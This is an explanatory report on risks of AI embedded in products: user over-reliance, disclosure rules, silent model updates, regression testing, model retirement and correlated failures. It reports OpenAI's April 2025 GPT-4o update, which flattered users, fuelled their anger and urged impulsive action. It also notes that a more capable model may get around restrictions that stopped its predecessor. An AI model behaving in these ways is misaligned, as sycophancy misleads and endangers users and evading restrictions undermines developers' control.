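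### Reliance and loss of skill

Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In another, radiologists reading mammograms received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were affected too, though less.

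The paper also cites an analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI did clearly better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The combination did best when the person was better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, human involvement tended to make the result worse. As models improve, the AI will be better at more tasks, and people will have good reason to stop checking its work. But people who stop checking are exposed when an update changes where the model makes errors.

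Teaching people where a model fails does not always make them more accurate when they use it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt that improved people's accuracy with an image classifier but not with a language model answering exam questions. One explanation is that a person may correctly distrust an answer and still be unable to find the right one. When the researchers instead measured how well people predicted the model's failures, the teaching did have an effect. Users therefore need to be able to do the task themselves as well as know when to check the model's answer.

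That ability may fade with disuse. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors' performance at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

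People who are still learning a skill may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. An embedded tool that completes the work unprompted gives people fewer opportunities to ask for explanations. However, the study tested participants only once, soon after a single task, so it is weak evidence about skill over a career.

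### Being told, and being able to refuse

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, although this doesn't cover tools that assist with standard editing. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or categorise them by their physical features must tell those people. Organisations must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a later amendment gave providers of generators already on the market a few more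 months to add the marks.

Article 50 therefore covers chatbots much better than it covers embedded AI that doesn't converse with anyone, such as a program that ranks search results or adjusts a forecast. The article contains no general duty to tell people about such programs. It also doesn't require a company to tell users that it has replaced one model with another, so a person could know that a writing assistant is AI and still face the problem in Bansal and colleagues' game.

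Some disclosures also depend on the user's memory, as when a student or journalist has to report which passages came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people and found that they misremembered what they had created with and without AI.

A notice about an update is more useful if it shows what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct a simple game-playing program and then judge whether the resulting update had improved it. People tend to assume it has. They judged better when shown the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the two behaved most differently. A language model has too many uses for one comparison to cover, but a company could show how its new model handles the tasks a particular customer does most.

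People who dislike a change may have no way to refuse it. Mohanty and colleagues note that with ordinary software, many people postpone updates or turn off automatic ones after a bad experience. When the model runs on a company's servers, users have no update to postpone. *The Silent Engine Swap* mentions a "No users" setting in Microsoft's documentation on OpenAI's models, dated July 2026, but judging by its name, the setting appears to be for whoever manages an organisation's account, and an employee may have no say in it.

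Chatbot users have at least been able to object when a model is replaced. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study by the researcher Lai, who found that some people mourn a replaced model and argues that companies should preserve users' autonomy during the change. Those users knew which model they had lost, but someone whose email program starts writing worse summaries may not know that it uses a model, and so may not think to ask for the old one back.

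When Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website on which Mohanty and colleagues based their experiment, introduced a new face-recognition model in April 2023, it kept the old one and let users switch between them. Anyone who doubted a result could run the same photograph through both.

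## What embedded AI implies for developers

Two groups of developers produce embedded AI. Suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general models and sell access to them over the internet. Builders put those models into products and usually can't see or change the parameters. Some companies do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A builder is responsible to its users for how a product behaves, but the supplier decides when the underlying model changes.

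### Why a product inherits changes in its model

The usual starting point is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers that sets out the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A machine learning system mixes its inputs together, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. For example, a program might predict house prices from floor area, age and location. If the pattern of floor areas changes, retraining may also change how much weight the program gives to age and location. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect.

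A general language model extends this problem to unrelated products, because it uses the same parameters for every task. A supplier that trains its model to write better code may also change how the model summarises emails, which would affect developers who use it only for summaries. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that with ordinary software, developers can see a new version of a component, test it and choose when to adopt it. A hosted model, however, can change behaviour while its name and address stay the same.

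Products also depend on model behaviour that developers never asked for in the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3, and found that updates made performance worse in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim answers between its May and August 2024 versions.

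Sometimes an improvement to a model causes faults in software built on it. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Prompt Migration*. Their company's program, Tursio, turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred fewer unstated rules, so it sometimes failed to sort results by date when a user asked about a trend. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100% on the company's own tests.

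Small faults matter more in a product that calls a model many times per query. Tursio makes 33 calls per query on average. If an update made each call fail 1% of the time, and any failure spoiled the result, about 28% of queries would go wrong.

### What an average score hides

Suppose a builder has 1,000 test cases. The current model passes 90% of them and its replacement passes 94%.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
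|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model failed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 70 cases and broke 30. The average shows only the net gain of 40, which would be the same if the update had fixed 40 and broken none. It also doesn't show who is affected. If all 30 broken cases came from one customer with 40 cases in the set, that customer's pass rate could fall from 100% to 25%.

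A model update can improve average scores by similar amounts on two tests but introduce far more new errors on one of them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* compared an older and a newer small model from the Qwen family. On school mathematics problems, the newer model scored 3.1 points higher but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems the older one had solved, or 2.6%. On multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 2.1 points higher but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the older one had answered correctly, or 29%.

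Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the same effect in leading commercial models. They ran 900 questions and instructions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
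|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so a product with easier tasks would probably have fewer changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored small differences in layout. A person might not care about those differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

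Many builders also use a second model to grade their product's results, so updating the grader can change the score even when the product stays the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade how well passages answered search queries. With one fixed prompt, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 mini, while with another prompt it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A builder who updates the product's model and the grader together can't tell which update changed the score.

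### Fixed versions, old cases and staged release

A developer's simplest protection is to request a fixed version of the model, so that it changes only when the developer chooses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found versioned names at all nine suppliers it examined, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently stood for. The general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Even with a fixed version, the supplier can still change the safety filters or standing instructions around the model.

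Outsiders can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that tracks the probabilities a model service returns for a single token. The test ran hourly on 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. There was no record of real changes to check against, so some of the 37 may be false alarms.

Before adopting a new version of a model, developers can run regression tests, which repeat the cases that used to work. In the example with 1,000 cases, these tests find 30 failures. Developers can then rewrite the prompts, keep the old model for the kinds of requests that failed, or decide that the failures don't matter.

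One run per test case isn't enough when a model's answers vary. If each of 1,000 cases passed 90% of the time under both the old and new versions, a single run of each version would show about 90 cases broken and 90 fixed, even though nothing had changed. Xu and Wu cite an experiment on smaller models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

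Sending risky requests back to the old model has limited benefit, because the old model also fails on requests that the update fixed. *No Universal Signal* tested this approach on the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to have broken, and found a clear overall gain in only one of three combinations of model and task.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the new model a small share of requests. This limits the harm from a faulty update, but only if someone can recognise the bad answers. If a product handles 100,000 requests a day and an update breaks 3% of them, a trial on 1% of the traffic produces 30 bad answers on the first day instead of 3,000.

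Suppliers can also try to train each new model to fail on fewer of the cases the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports a training method that does this without lowering overall accuracy, but only for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed its tests and a staged trial, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

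OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Combining parts can therefore produce unexpected harms as well as unexpected gains, even when a developer has tested each part separately.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its standard tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update.

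The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. People often like to be agreed with, so flattery could help a model do better in the trial.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained about the model's tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

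Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

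One possible test appears in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), which scores a model by

S = U − F,

where U is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after a right suggestion, and F is the share of its right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. A model that corrects 80% and abandons 10% scores 0.7, while one that accepts every suggestion scores zero. This would catch a model that gives way on facts, but not one that encourages someone to send an angry message.

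### Notice and retirement

OpenAI could return to the old GPT-4o because it still had it, but a developer building on a supplier's model can keep using a fixed version only until the supplier retires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) summarises what the three largest suppliers promise about retirement.

| Supplier | Promise |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews |
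| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, published earliest retirement dates, and preservation of retired models' parameters |
| Google | Published earliest shutdown dates for generally available models, and at least two weeks for previews |

Preserving a model's parameters doesn't mean that builders can go on using it.

Kim also searched public code on GitHub, where programmers share their work, to see how developers respond when a model is retired. An estimated 82% of the changes that moved a program off a retired model came after the shutdown date. Not all of these programs had broken. Among the late changes that two coders checked, 40% were repairs to a working product, and most of the rest mentioned no failure.

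Longer notice may help users make changes before a shutdown. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of changes came after the shutdown. For an OpenAI service that had a year's notice, the figure was about 14%, but that service also took more work to replace, which may have encouraged its users to plan. When OpenAI gave six months' notice for an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, 97% of changes still came late.

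In 94% of cases, programmers had written the model's name into the program's source code instead of a settings file. When the model was gone, some products hid the failure from users. One app for identifying dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever" because its code turned the error into an ordinary-looking result.

### Shared failure

When many products use one model, they can all fail together. Suppose each of 100 products has a 1% chance of failing on any day, so that on average one fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the products fail only when their shared model does, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail together three or four times a year.

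In Kim's data, builders made fixes at 25 times the earlier weekly rate in the week after each of three Anthropic model retirements. Few could switch models quickly, since only about 3% of these changes were in programs that already routed requests through software able to call different models.

Using a second supplier protects a product from an outage, but it gives less protection from wrong answers. Suppose a developer uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. The checker misses one error in ten if their errors are independent, but half if they share half their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of larger and more accurate models are highly correlated even when the models come from different suppliers. As models improve, a developer may therefore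 see fewer errors but get less benefit from checking one model with another.

### What suppliers must tell builders

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, and keep it up to date, for companies that intend to build those models into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for these companies to meet their own duties under the Act. It must also cover other information, including acceptable uses, input and output formats, and what the companies need to integrate the model. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

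Documentation helps only if it describes the model a builder is using. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine suppliers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in those tests. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competing uses, which may discourage independent checks.

Abraham and Bucknall also argue that current rules rely on terms such as "material" change without making clear when a supplier must disclose an update or test again. They propose requiring a full new evaluation after a large change in capability, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged notice after a change to a component such as a filter. They leave the exact thresholds open.

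### When a model improves suddenly

A sudden gain in capability can remove a limit that a product relied on. Suppose a builder gives an assistant access to a company's live systems, partly because tests show that it almost never completes a task of 50 steps. As in the earlier 50-step example, small gains in accuracy per step would raise its success rate in stages, giving the builder several chances to notice. But a single update that raised accuracy per step from 90% to 99% would raise the success rate from under 1% to 60%. Because the software has no rule against long tasks, it would not stop the new model from completing them.

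Regression tests won't reveal this change, because they check for abilities the old model had. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well as the permanent one. The supplier's safety tests may not cover the new ability either, especially if the builder's harness gives the model better tools or memory than the supplier used. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses show how much a harness can affect performance.

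Steady gains carry a different risk, because each one may be too small to prompt a new safety test. If a developer repeats its safety tests only when a score rises by more than five points over the previous version, ten updates of three points each will add 30 points without triggering any tests. Developers can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full tests.

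Developers also can't rely as much on a model's limitations as a safeguard. If an assistant must never alter customer records, giving it read-only access is safer than relying on its poor performance on long tasks. A more capable model may still get around a restriction that stopped its predecessor, so the developer has to test the restriction again with each new model.
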